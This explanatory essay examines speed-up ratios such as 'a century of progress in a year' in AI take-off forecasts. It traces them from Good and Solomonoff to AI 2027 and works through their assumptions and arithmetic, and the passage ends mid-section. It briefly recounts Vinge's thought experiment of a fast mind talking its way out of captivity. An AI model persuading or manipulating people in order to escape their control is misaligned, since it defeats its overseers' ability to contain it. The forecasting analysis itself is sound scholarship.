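# A century of progress in a year: speed-up ratios in AI take-off forecasts and the case against them

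## What does it mean to say that one year of AI work equals a century of human progress?

AI forecasters use the term "take-off" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. They expect this because AI systems may learn to do the research that produces better AI systems faster than people can. Forecasters often express the pace as a speed-up ratio, a claim of the form "one year with AI equals N years without it". In some forecasts, N is a hundred or more.

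The plainest published version dates from April 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained in *Takeoff Forecast* that under a 100x multiplier "research that would take humans a century, happens in a year". Their forecast is a technical supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over research at a fictional company, OpenBrain. The multiplier applies only to AI algorithms, so the century is one of AI research, not medicine or physics. It also grows as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 25 once AI systems can do the work of the best human AI researchers, faster and in greater numbers, and at 250 once the systems far surpass those researchers, so it reaches 100 somewhere in between. Their median forecast for the whole take-off, from AI that outdoes the best coders to AI that outdoes the best humans at every cognitive task,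 is about one year.

### Thinking speed, research effort and progress

People who repeat the claim often run together three different things that could happen a hundred times faster.

The comparison can refer to time spent thinking. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a very capable person who can think sixty times faster, so that a minute for everyone else is like an hour for them. Time counted this way is called subjective time. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person has 100 subjective years in every calendar year. It won't necessarily discover anything in those years, since it may spend many of them waiting for a computer to finish a job.

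Another is research effort, measured in researcher-years. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and starts running AI systems that can do the work of 100,000. It now gets a century's worth of its old labour every year, even if no single system thinks faster than a person. Ten thousand systems working at ten times human speed would supply the same effort, but only ten subjective years would pass for each system in a calendar year.

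The last is progress: results that humans would have needed 100 years to reach. This is what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by their multiplier.

Thinking speed and research effort are inputs. They go into research, and progress is what comes out. To get from one to the other you need some theory of how research works, and in particular of what holds it up. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computer chips, and the chips run no faster because the researcher does. Extra workers also help less than their number suggests. (Kokotajlo and Lifland fall back on the old line about nine women and a one-month baby.)

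In *AI 2027*, AI increases the labour going into research far more than it speeds up progress. In March 2027 of the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI system that writes code better than any human. AI Futures Project counts this workforce as equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million coder-years of labour per calendar year. Algorithmic progress becomes 4 times faster. By September, 300,000 copies of a better system are thinking at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year's thinking every week. Progress is also about 50 times faster by then, but the two figures match by coincidence. The workforce supplies vastly more than 50 times the old labour, and a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the speed-up to 50.

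The same gap appears outside fiction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, points out that this doesn't amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

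### An AI that thinks 30 times faster

The claim that "each year of AI work equals a human century" could refer to calendar years or to the AI's subjective years. An AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person gets through a subjective year in about 12 days (365 ÷ 30), and so through 30 of them in a calendar year. One calendar year would then hold 100 years of progress at the human pace if the claim refers to calendar years, but 30 × 100 = 3,000 if it refers to subjective years.

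To fit a century of human progress into one calendar year, this AI has to produce 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3, years of human progress in each of its 30 subjective years. So it must be more productive per hour of thought than the people it replaces, or there must be many copies of it. Either way, the AI and any copies need a supply of experiments.

In *AI 2027*, the amount of progress per year of coding work starts out far lower. Coding tasks go 30 times faster but progress only 4 times faster, so coding that would have taken a year without the speed-up yields 4/30 of a year of progress, or about seven weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the 30-fold speed-up by how long tasks take, and say the AI need not think or write 30 times faster than a human. It could also finish tasks sooner by making fewer mistakes.

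### What counts as progress in AI

Researchers trace AI progress to two sources. The first is computing power, or compute. A company uses compute to train models, to run them, and to test research ideas (experiment compute), and these uses compete for the same chips. In June 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for the experiments they design. Running more researchers would leave less compute for other uses.

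The second source is algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. Many writers call it software progress, using "software" broadly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include the model's design, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary programs that lets a model use tools. They also distinguish gains in efficiency from gains in capability, and concede that capability is much harder to quantify. You can measure efficiency by how much compute an old result now takes, but it is harder to say how much progress OpenAI made when it turned GPT-3.5, a model that few people outside the field had used, into ChatGPT.

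Forecasters combine the two sources into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A company with ten times the chips, and algorithms that need a tenth of the compute, has 100 times the effective compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that this measure converts better algorithms into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Because the numbers get large, people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a hundredfold gain is two OOMs.

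When progress is counted in orders of magnitude, the contributions from compute and algorithms add together, so speeding up algorithms alone has a smaller effect on overall progress. AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to each. If AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times faster while compute grows at its normal speed, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5, which *AI 2027* gives as "about 5x". A 100x multiplier on algorithmic progress gives roughly 50x overall. A century of algorithmic progress in a year would therefore amount to about half a century of overall AI progress, if compute keeps growing at its usual pace.

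Forecasts of this kind focus on algorithms because feedback could be fastest there. A company can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it, without first building a chip factory. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI systems can design and build better ones. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed and all the gains come from algorithmic progress made by AI.

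The amount of progress meant by "a year of progress" therefore varies between sources. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness, equates a decade of algorithmic progress with five or more orders of magnitude, or about half an order per year. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, gave even odds that full automation would compress three years of AI progress into one. Kokotajlo and Lifland translate his three years as three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is more than one order per year because Davidson's years include the growth in compute. Five orders of magnitude are therefore ten years of progress in Aschenbrenner's unit and four or five in Davidson's. 80,000 Hours also cites Davidson's estimate, but illustrates it with a workforce that grows from 10 million AI workers to 270 million,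 a factor of 27, and adds that the workers would also be smarter. A reader could reasonably take "three years in one" to mean a 27-fold change or a several-thousand-fold one.

### The human-only baseline

The century of human progress in these forecasts is hypothetical. It is the research that humans would do without AI help, and every speed-up ratio compares progress with a baseline like this. In AXRP's podcast *50* (2026), Lifland describes the multiplier as the rate of software progress compared with "if it were just humans", which doesn't specify how many humans there are or what machines they have.

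Kokotajlo and Lifland's written definition is more careful. The multiplier is the number of weeks of work without AI systems from after 2024 that would bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with them. If five weeks without them would match one week with them, the multiplier is 5. The appendix has a stricter rule about tools, under which AI in the human-only world may play only a "static role", such as generating training data or being the subject of an experiment, and may not help anyone choose, design or carry out the research.

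When they estimate how many years humans alone would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, they use a second baseline that holds different things fixed.

| | Baseline for the multiplier | Baseline for the years between milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Their number keeps growing on its past trend | Their number stays fixed |
| Compute | At the level past trends would give, with about 1% of further scaling at most | Fixed hardware, and no training run larger than the one behind the starting system |
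| AI tools | Static role only | Humans cannot use the new system to speed up their research |

"What humans would have done in a century" could mean progress with a fixed number of researchers or with a number that keeps growing on its normal trend. This difference, shown in the first row, hardly matters over a one-year take-off, because a workforce on a normal trend doesn't grow much in a year. But if the number of researchers doubled every ten years, a century would contain about 150 times as much research effort as a century with a fixed staff.

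Kokotajlo and Lifland tie the baseline to a trend, and to OpenBrain's trend in particular, because if each company's multiplier depended on its actual human staff, a company could raise its multiplier by firing people. The AI would be no better, but the humans-only alternative would be worse. The drawback is that the multiplier no longer describes any real company's staff, and they call their solution the "least bad" one they found.

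Human research may also slow down as the easy discoveries run out, and the multiplier applies to the slow periods as well as the fast ones. In an example from AI Futures Project, the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research. With a 100x multiplier, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if humans would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, the AI systems would run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and the halving would stop.

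"A century of human progress" has to mean a century in which progress slows a great deal from its current pace, and forecasters have to guess how much. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. A hundred years at that rate would be 200 doublings, a factor of about 10^60. Davidson's model of take-off assumes by default that software can improve by a factor of 10^12 at most, and at two doublings a year it would reach that limit in 20 years.

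### Time ratios and rate ratios

Forecasters can express a speed-up as a time ratio or a rate ratio. A time ratio is the time humans alone would need to reach a particular milestone, divided by the time taken with AI. A rate ratio is the slope of a capability score after some date, divided by its slope before that date. "A century in a year" is a time ratio, but most of the speed-ups anyone can measure are rate ratios.

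The rate ratio and the time ratio agree only if human progress would have continued at a constant rate. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year, AI research raises that to 40, and the next milestone is 20 points away. The rate ratio is 4, and the milestone takes six months with AI. If humans had kept gaining 10 points a year, they would have needed two years, so the time ratio is also 4. If they had slowed to 5 points a year, they would have needed four years, and the time ratio would be 8. For a milestone that humans would never have reached without AI, the time ratio is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland notice this and say they aren't sure how to handle it.

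Rate ratios have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the date chosen for the break between the slower and faster periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score, and an online post from 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two*, looks for a change in the index's growth rate among Anthropic's recent models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break to the next model, Opus 4.6, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The post also calculates a speed-up of 3 by comparing times, since the score rose by about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken around six months.

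None of those figures uses a baseline of humans working without AI. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, the institute behind the index, finds that "reasoning" models improve roughly two to three times faster than other models, but it doesn't use such a baseline either. Each of these comparisons is between recent progress in AI and other progress in AI. The researchers behind the older trend already had some help from AI tools, so if those tools were useful, a ratio against that trend will understate the gain over humans alone. The ratio can also overstate the gain, because the score rises when a company buys more chips, whoever is doing the research.

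## Where did the idea of compressed centuries come from?

People were making versions of this argument when AI barely existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good then gave the reasoning that most later forecasts start from.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would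 build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

The argument explains why improvement might carry on without people, but not how fast. If each machine designed a better successor but took longer to do it than the machine before, the explosion might last for centuries. Good had some reasons to expect a faster one. He suspected that a machine no better than a person would cost too much to be worth building, but that perhaps twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. If so, the gap between the two is small. He also guessed that computer components might come to pulse a million times faster than the brain's, though he expected the machine to need a huge number of them working in parallel. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had predicted explosive development in science, with giant strides every month, but he had no calculation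 to support this.

### Solomonoff's hundredfold research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff calculated what happens when some of the researchers who make computers cheaper are themselves computers. He had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field.

His model tracks two quantities. The first, *c*, is the size of the computer science community, including both people and human-level machines. The second, *x*, is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start.

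dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the top line, the community grows at the rate new machines are added, which equals yearly spending, *R*, times the computing power a dollar buys. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the bottom line, computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community stuck at its original size would double the power per dollar every four years, the rate he assumed for his own time, and one twice as large would double it every two years.

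Combine the lines, and *x* drops out:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c², the community's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its size, and its size reaches infinity on a particular date. If the rate were proportional to size alone, growth would be exponential and the community would still be finite on any date. Solomonoff put the date of infinite size at 4.62 years after the start if *R* is 1, 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1, and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01. (Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times, such as 11.0 years for the middle case.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays that date by less than 17 years.

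He picked the middle case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million, so matching the computer science community would take 10,000 such machines and cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 2036.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he thought the likely cause was the assumption that engineers would keep finding new technologies to make computing cheaper. He estimated instead that the community would grow to at least 100 times its original size within the 11 years. He then listed achievements of the previous hundred years, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power and lasers, and asked his readers to imagine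 getting all of them "in a single year".

This is the century-in-a-year claim, made forty years before *AI 2027* and applied to all of science. Solomonoff reasoned that 100 times as many researchers would make 100 times as many discoveries. But his equations assume this rule without showing that it holds, and they apply it only to the price of computing. They don't cover technologies such as aeroplanes, which people have to build and test. Solomonoff himself thought the one-for-one rule was too cautious. In an afterthought, he argued that the parts of one large machine would share ideas far better than scientists who have to talk to each other, so a machine *n* times as large would do much more than *n* times the science.

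Most of the speed-up in the model also comes shortly before the infinity. In the 11-year case, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity, and 100 times about six weeks before. By then, almost 11 years in, research is going 100 times as fast as at the start, but the total done so far is only about 52 years' work for the original community, enough for 13 doublings of computing power per dollar. To get a century of progress in a year, the community would have to stay at 100 times its original size for the next twelve months.

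### Doubling every two subjective years

Another version needs no calculus. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. He started from the observation that engineers were doubling computer speeds about every two years. Suppose human-level AI systems take over the engineering, and run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes them two years. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The total time in years is

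S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …

Doubling every term of S = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … gives 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which is 4 + S. So 2S = 4 + S, and S = 4, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Yudkowsky counts subjective time and assumes that each doubling of computer speed takes two subjective years. A century of ordinary progress is therefore 50 doublings, which make computers about 10^15 times faster. The first two doublings take three calendar years. The other 48, equal to 96 years of ordinary progress, all happen in the fourth year, as does every later century of progress.

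This only works if the fiftieth doubling takes no more thought than the first and no part of the job takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose instead that manufacturing the new chips for each doubling takes three months, however fast the designers think. Then there can be at most four doublings a year. That is equivalent to eight years of ordinary progress, far short of a hundred, and progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

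When the economist Robin Hanson quoted the scenario in 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it", and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would go on forever. He still called the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence as opposed to speed. On his website, he describes everything he dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a later version of the essay, in which the numbers meet in 2021, and compares it with the old joke that Elvis impersonators, at their current rate of growth, will make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

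### Faster minds and better minds

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already doubted that speed alone would achieve much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the arrival of humans. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make a comparable jump. Vinge concluded that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century. Taken literally, that is a ratio of 10,000 to 1, though he based it on an analogy, not a calculation.

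Vinge then distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human mind that runs faster. His example was a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk their way out. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give a very fast dog mind any human insight.

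A subjective century might be no help to a mind that lacks the right ideas. But a speed-up ratio can also be too low, because a better mind might have an idea in an afternoon that ordinary researchers would never have had.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the distinction more precise in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He called Solomonoff and Yudkowsky's argument the "speed explosion", kept "intelligence explosion" for Good's, and pointed out that either could happen without the other. They could also happen together. Suppose a machine needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. Speed and intelligence would then both pass any limit within four calendar years. After seven generations, the machine would be 128 times as fast but only about twice as intelligent, assuming intelligence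 can be measured on a scale where "10% more intelligent" makes sense.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* had defined superintelligence by quality, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added two other forms. A "speed superintelligence" does what a human mind can do, only much faster, and a "collective superintelligence" combines large numbers of smaller minds to gain its advantage. These correspond to subjective time and research effort, respectively. Bostrom calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a person could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right (eight million hours is about 900 years), but it measures only how much thinking is done. Bostrom noted that the outside world would seem almost to stand still for such a mind, so it would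 prefer to work with digital objects. It would have to wait subjective centuries for the result of a physical experiment.

### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Ray Kurzweil's best-known figure resembles these claims but has a different basis. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He thought that the record of technology shows exponential growth, whereas most people take an "intuitive linear" view of the future and expect each decade to bring as much change as the last.

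The 20,000-year figure follows from his estimate that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. Half of that total comes in the last decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. On this trend, the first year to bring a century of progress is about 2067.

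Kurzweil expected machines to overtake people, but his figure of 20,000 years of progress in a century does not depend on AI doing the research. He got it by extending a past trend, and it compares progress with the pace of 2001 held constant for a hundred years, rather than with what humans would do without AI. If human researchers kept the trend going with ordinary tools, his figure would still be right, but the speed-up ratio from AI would be 1.

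### Hanson's objections

Kurzweil concluded from history that progress keeps accelerating. Hanson looked at the same history and asked why computers hadn't improved faster every time more people worked on them. He asked this during a September 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's passage was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, and asked what set the doubling time for computers. If it was the thinking of all humanity, computers should have improved faster as the population grew. The population had tripled since 1930, but doubling times hadn't tracked it. If it was the thinking of hardware designers, half a century of growth in their numbers should have cut the doubling time in proportion. Hanson didn't believe it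 had, though he was going by his impression and asked whether anyone on the list had figures. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of designers next year would halve the doubling time.

This objection hits Solomonoff too, since the bottom line of his model says that twice as many researchers will halve the doubling time.

Earlier in the same discussion, Hanson had pointed out that processors had become far faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that the world's computers might still be too weak to make a difference. He suggested that once their total power was thousands or millions of times that of all human brains, and they had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its existing rate, everything might then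 double every two years, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, responded to Yudkowsky's passage by objecting that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make growth exponential, but not why it would make growth explode.

In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge later suggested that the explosion could fail if the most that software can do grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add the same amount to what software can do, and doubling what software can do would require squaring the power. Faster chips would still help, but the proportional gains would shrink.

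Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which claims to have found tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It wants investors to fund years of private tool-making, after which it will suddenly take over much of the world economy. Hanson doubted that anyone should invest, because companies have always used tools to make better tools, and the result has been ordinary economic growth. He also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make it better at building tools. The team invented the mouse but didn't get far ahead of the rest of the industry.

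In the same year, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which took about 15 years to double, might one day double every few weeks, a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. But in the debate he disputed that one project could reach that pace alone, by improving itself while everyone else carried on as before.

Yudkowsky (2008) conceded some of this in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which considered what would happen to Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, if Intel's engineers had much slower or much faster computers on their desks. He thought the doubling time might only change from 18 months to 17 or 19, because computing power wasn't what held the engineers back. In his 1996 scenario, by contrast, the engineers themselves run on the chips, so a faster chip speeds up all their thinking, though it still doesn't speed up the factory.

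Yudkowsky later turned Good's argument into an economic question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much extra intelligence you get by using existing intelligence to improve itself, which he calls the returns on "cognitive reinvestment". If the returns are high enough, there's an explosion, and if they aren't, the result is something like what happened with Engelbart.

### A decade in a year

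Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, gave the argument its modern form in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He applied it to algorithms instead of chips, so the AI researchers no longer had to wait for factories to make new chips. He also estimated how much work they would do and how much progress would result.

Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers, so this would be several hundred thousand times as many, which he rounded up to a million-fold increase in research effort. A company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, such as one million at about 100 times human speed instead of 100 million at about five times.

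Aschenbrenner took his figure for progress from the trend in algorithms, which he put at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. A decade at that rate is 10 × 0.5 = 5 orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. If automated researchers make progress ten times faster, they achieve the same gain in a year. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, which Aschenbrenner defends by arguing that it is very small compared with a millionfold increase in research effort.

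The sixth root of a million is ten, so he needs only the modest assumption that the pace of progress grows with the sixth root of research effort. If it grew with the cube root, the same workforce would make progress 100 times faster, and the forecast would be a century in a year instead of a decade. The two forecasts therefore differ only in this exponent, which nobody has measured for anything like a million-fold increase in researchers.

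Aschenbrenner accepts that a million times the effort won't bring a million times the progress, because the new researchers will have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. But he finds it hard to believe that they couldn't use those chips ten times more effectively, by trying ideas at small scale first, making fewer mistakes and learning from every experiment the company has ever run. He also concedes that some parts of a researcher's job may resist automation for longer. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at the old pace, AI can't make the whole job go more than ten times faster. He allows an extra year or two for AI to master those parts before the explosion is fully under way.

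Aschenbrenner also accepts that ideas get harder to find. Laboratories have had to keep adding researchers to maintain the pace of progress, so one could argue that the 100 million automated researchers will only maintain it. He replies that past growth in research effort was nowhere near a million-fold, and that it would be a strange coincidence if an increase that large were exactly enough to hold progress steady. He rules out an overnight explosion, but still expects AI to go from automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems in about a year, or a few years at most.

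The last bottleneck is that there may be a limit to how much algorithms can improve. Aschenbrenner answers that researchers found five orders of magnitude of improvement in the past decade, so there are probably at least another five to find. That would be enough for a decade of progress in a year. At five orders of magnitude per decade, a century of progress would take 50, and he doesn't claim that algorithms can improve by anything like that much.

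## How did AI 2027 calculate its multipliers?

Aschenbrenner assumed a tenfold speed-up and defended it as modest. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to derive theirs from smaller estimates. They published their survey results, their guesses and the code for their simulation, so anyone can redo most of the calculations and see which inputs the answer depends on.

AI 2027's progress multiplier compares two versions of the same leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research (the "with-AI" condition) and one that isn't allowed to (the "without-AI" condition).

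Kokotajlo and Lifland set out four milestones and assume that the company reaches the first in March 2027. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long humans alone would take to cross it and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Calendar years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
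| Superhuman coder | Codes as well as the company's best coder, 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the best human researcher by twice as much as the best beats the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 |
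| Artificial superintelligence | Beats the best human professional by twice as much as the best beats the median, at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

The times are medians, and the ranges in brackets are 80% intervals, with a 10% chance of a value below the range and a 10% chance of one above it. "Twice as much" means squaring the ratio, so if the best researcher is worth three median researchers, a superintelligent researcher is worth nine of the best.

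### From human years to calendar years

With a multiplier of 5, four years of human research would take 0.8 of a year. But the AI gets better during that time, so Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier climb exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If humans would need *H* years to cross a gap, and the multiplier climbs from *a* to *b* as the AI crosses it, the calendar time is

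T = H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

For the last gap, this comes to 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) ÷ ln 8, or 0.16 years, the same as the median in their simulation. The formula also gives their figure of 0.3 years for the 19-year gap. For the four-year gap, it gives 0.4 years, which falls to about a third of a year after allowing for the 15% chance that there is no gap.

In the last step, AI does in about two months what would take humans alone about a century. The three medians for human research add up to 118 years for the whole take-off, and the last step accounts for four-fifths of that.

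The calendar times add up to nine months, but the median forecast for the whole take-off is 13 months, ending in April 2028. The median for the whole is longer than the sum of the medians because there is a large chance of steps taking far longer than expected. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 0.01 years (about four days) to more than 100 years, and the interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

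The story in *AI 2027* reaches that point in December 2027, four months before the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said the team did the take-off forecast fairly late, when changing the story's take-off speed would have taken a lot of work. The forecast influenced how they spaced the milestones, but it was mostly an explanation of their reasoning.

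### Why a hundredfold gain in coding becomes a fivefold gain in progress

The size of the AI workforce depends on how many chips the company has. AI Futures Project expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) in 2027. If OpenBrain uses 5% of them to run AI researchers, it can run about 200,000 copies, each producing around 400 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. An AI worker may use several copies at once, so the 200,000 copies count as only 50,000 sped-up humans. That is about 30 for each human researcher OpenBrain was expected to employ, which implies roughly 1,700 human researchers.

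Thirty times as many workers, each working 30 times as fast, do 900 times as much labour. Working out how much progress that labour produces is harder.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out, and a superhuman coder takes over only the second part. They guess that coding would go about 100 times faster, counting both the extra copies and their skill. People would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so overall progress would speed up far less. To estimate by how much, they list the ways a company could use such fast coding to get more out of its chips, and multiply the gains. They later extended the list to superhuman researchers.

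| Effect on the speed of progress | From superhuman coders | Further effect of superhuman researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots, because the workers are copies of each other | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
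| Better choice of experiments, from having more researchers | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better choice of experiments, from having better researchers | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Total multiplier | 5.8 | 417 |

As an example of the top row, a company might give each of five teams 20% of its chips. If it gave one team all of them today, that team might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote its next experiment. If writing code took no time, the team could go about five times faster, and the company could use all its chips on its best idea.

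The total of 5.8 has a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded it down to 5 and called it "just a guess".

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a similar method to estimate that humans alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. They put a 15% chance on zero years because the first superhuman coder may already be as good at the rest of research. If it only needs new training exercises, and these need no more compute than the old ones, human engineers might build them in about two years. If the exercises need much more compute, researchers have to make the algorithms more efficient first, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guess five years. They also guess five years if the AI needs a scientific advance, such as a way of learning from less data. They expect years rather than decades because AI researchers overcame many such barriers in the past decade,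 for example in game-playing systems.

### Three routes to 25

The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher matters most because Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the later multipliers from it. They estimated it in three ways.

AI 2027 extended its list of separate gains and got a multiplier of 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. It judged this too high and settled on 25, because its two other estimates, which it considered more reliable, were 26 and 24.

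Kokotajlo and Lifland were probably right to distrust the 417. Lists of separate gains tend to count the same gain more than once, since a company that has already cut an experiment to a tenth of its size has less to save by stopping it early. Their third estimate relies on interviews with five AI researchers, who guessed both the separate gains and the overall speed-up. Multiplying the separate gains gave an average of 14, but the same people's direct answers averaged 5. The multiplier for superhuman coders also comes from a list of this kind, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem, and say the 417 is a reason to think 5 may be too high as well.

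#### 26, from a chain of hypotheticals

The estimate of 26 begins with an imaginary company whose human staff all start working 30 times faster. Its chips don't speed up, so in each subjective hour a researcher gets 1/30 of the compute they had before. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much that would slow the researchers down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked AI safety researchers in an informal Slack poll how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute. Six replied, and their answers ranged from 20% to 100% of their current speed, with a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 40% because researchers at the leading companies probably depend more on compute than safety researchers do. They also ran a Twitter poll, which got 185 answers, but it was about having ten times more compute, and the calculation requires an estimate of the effect of having less.

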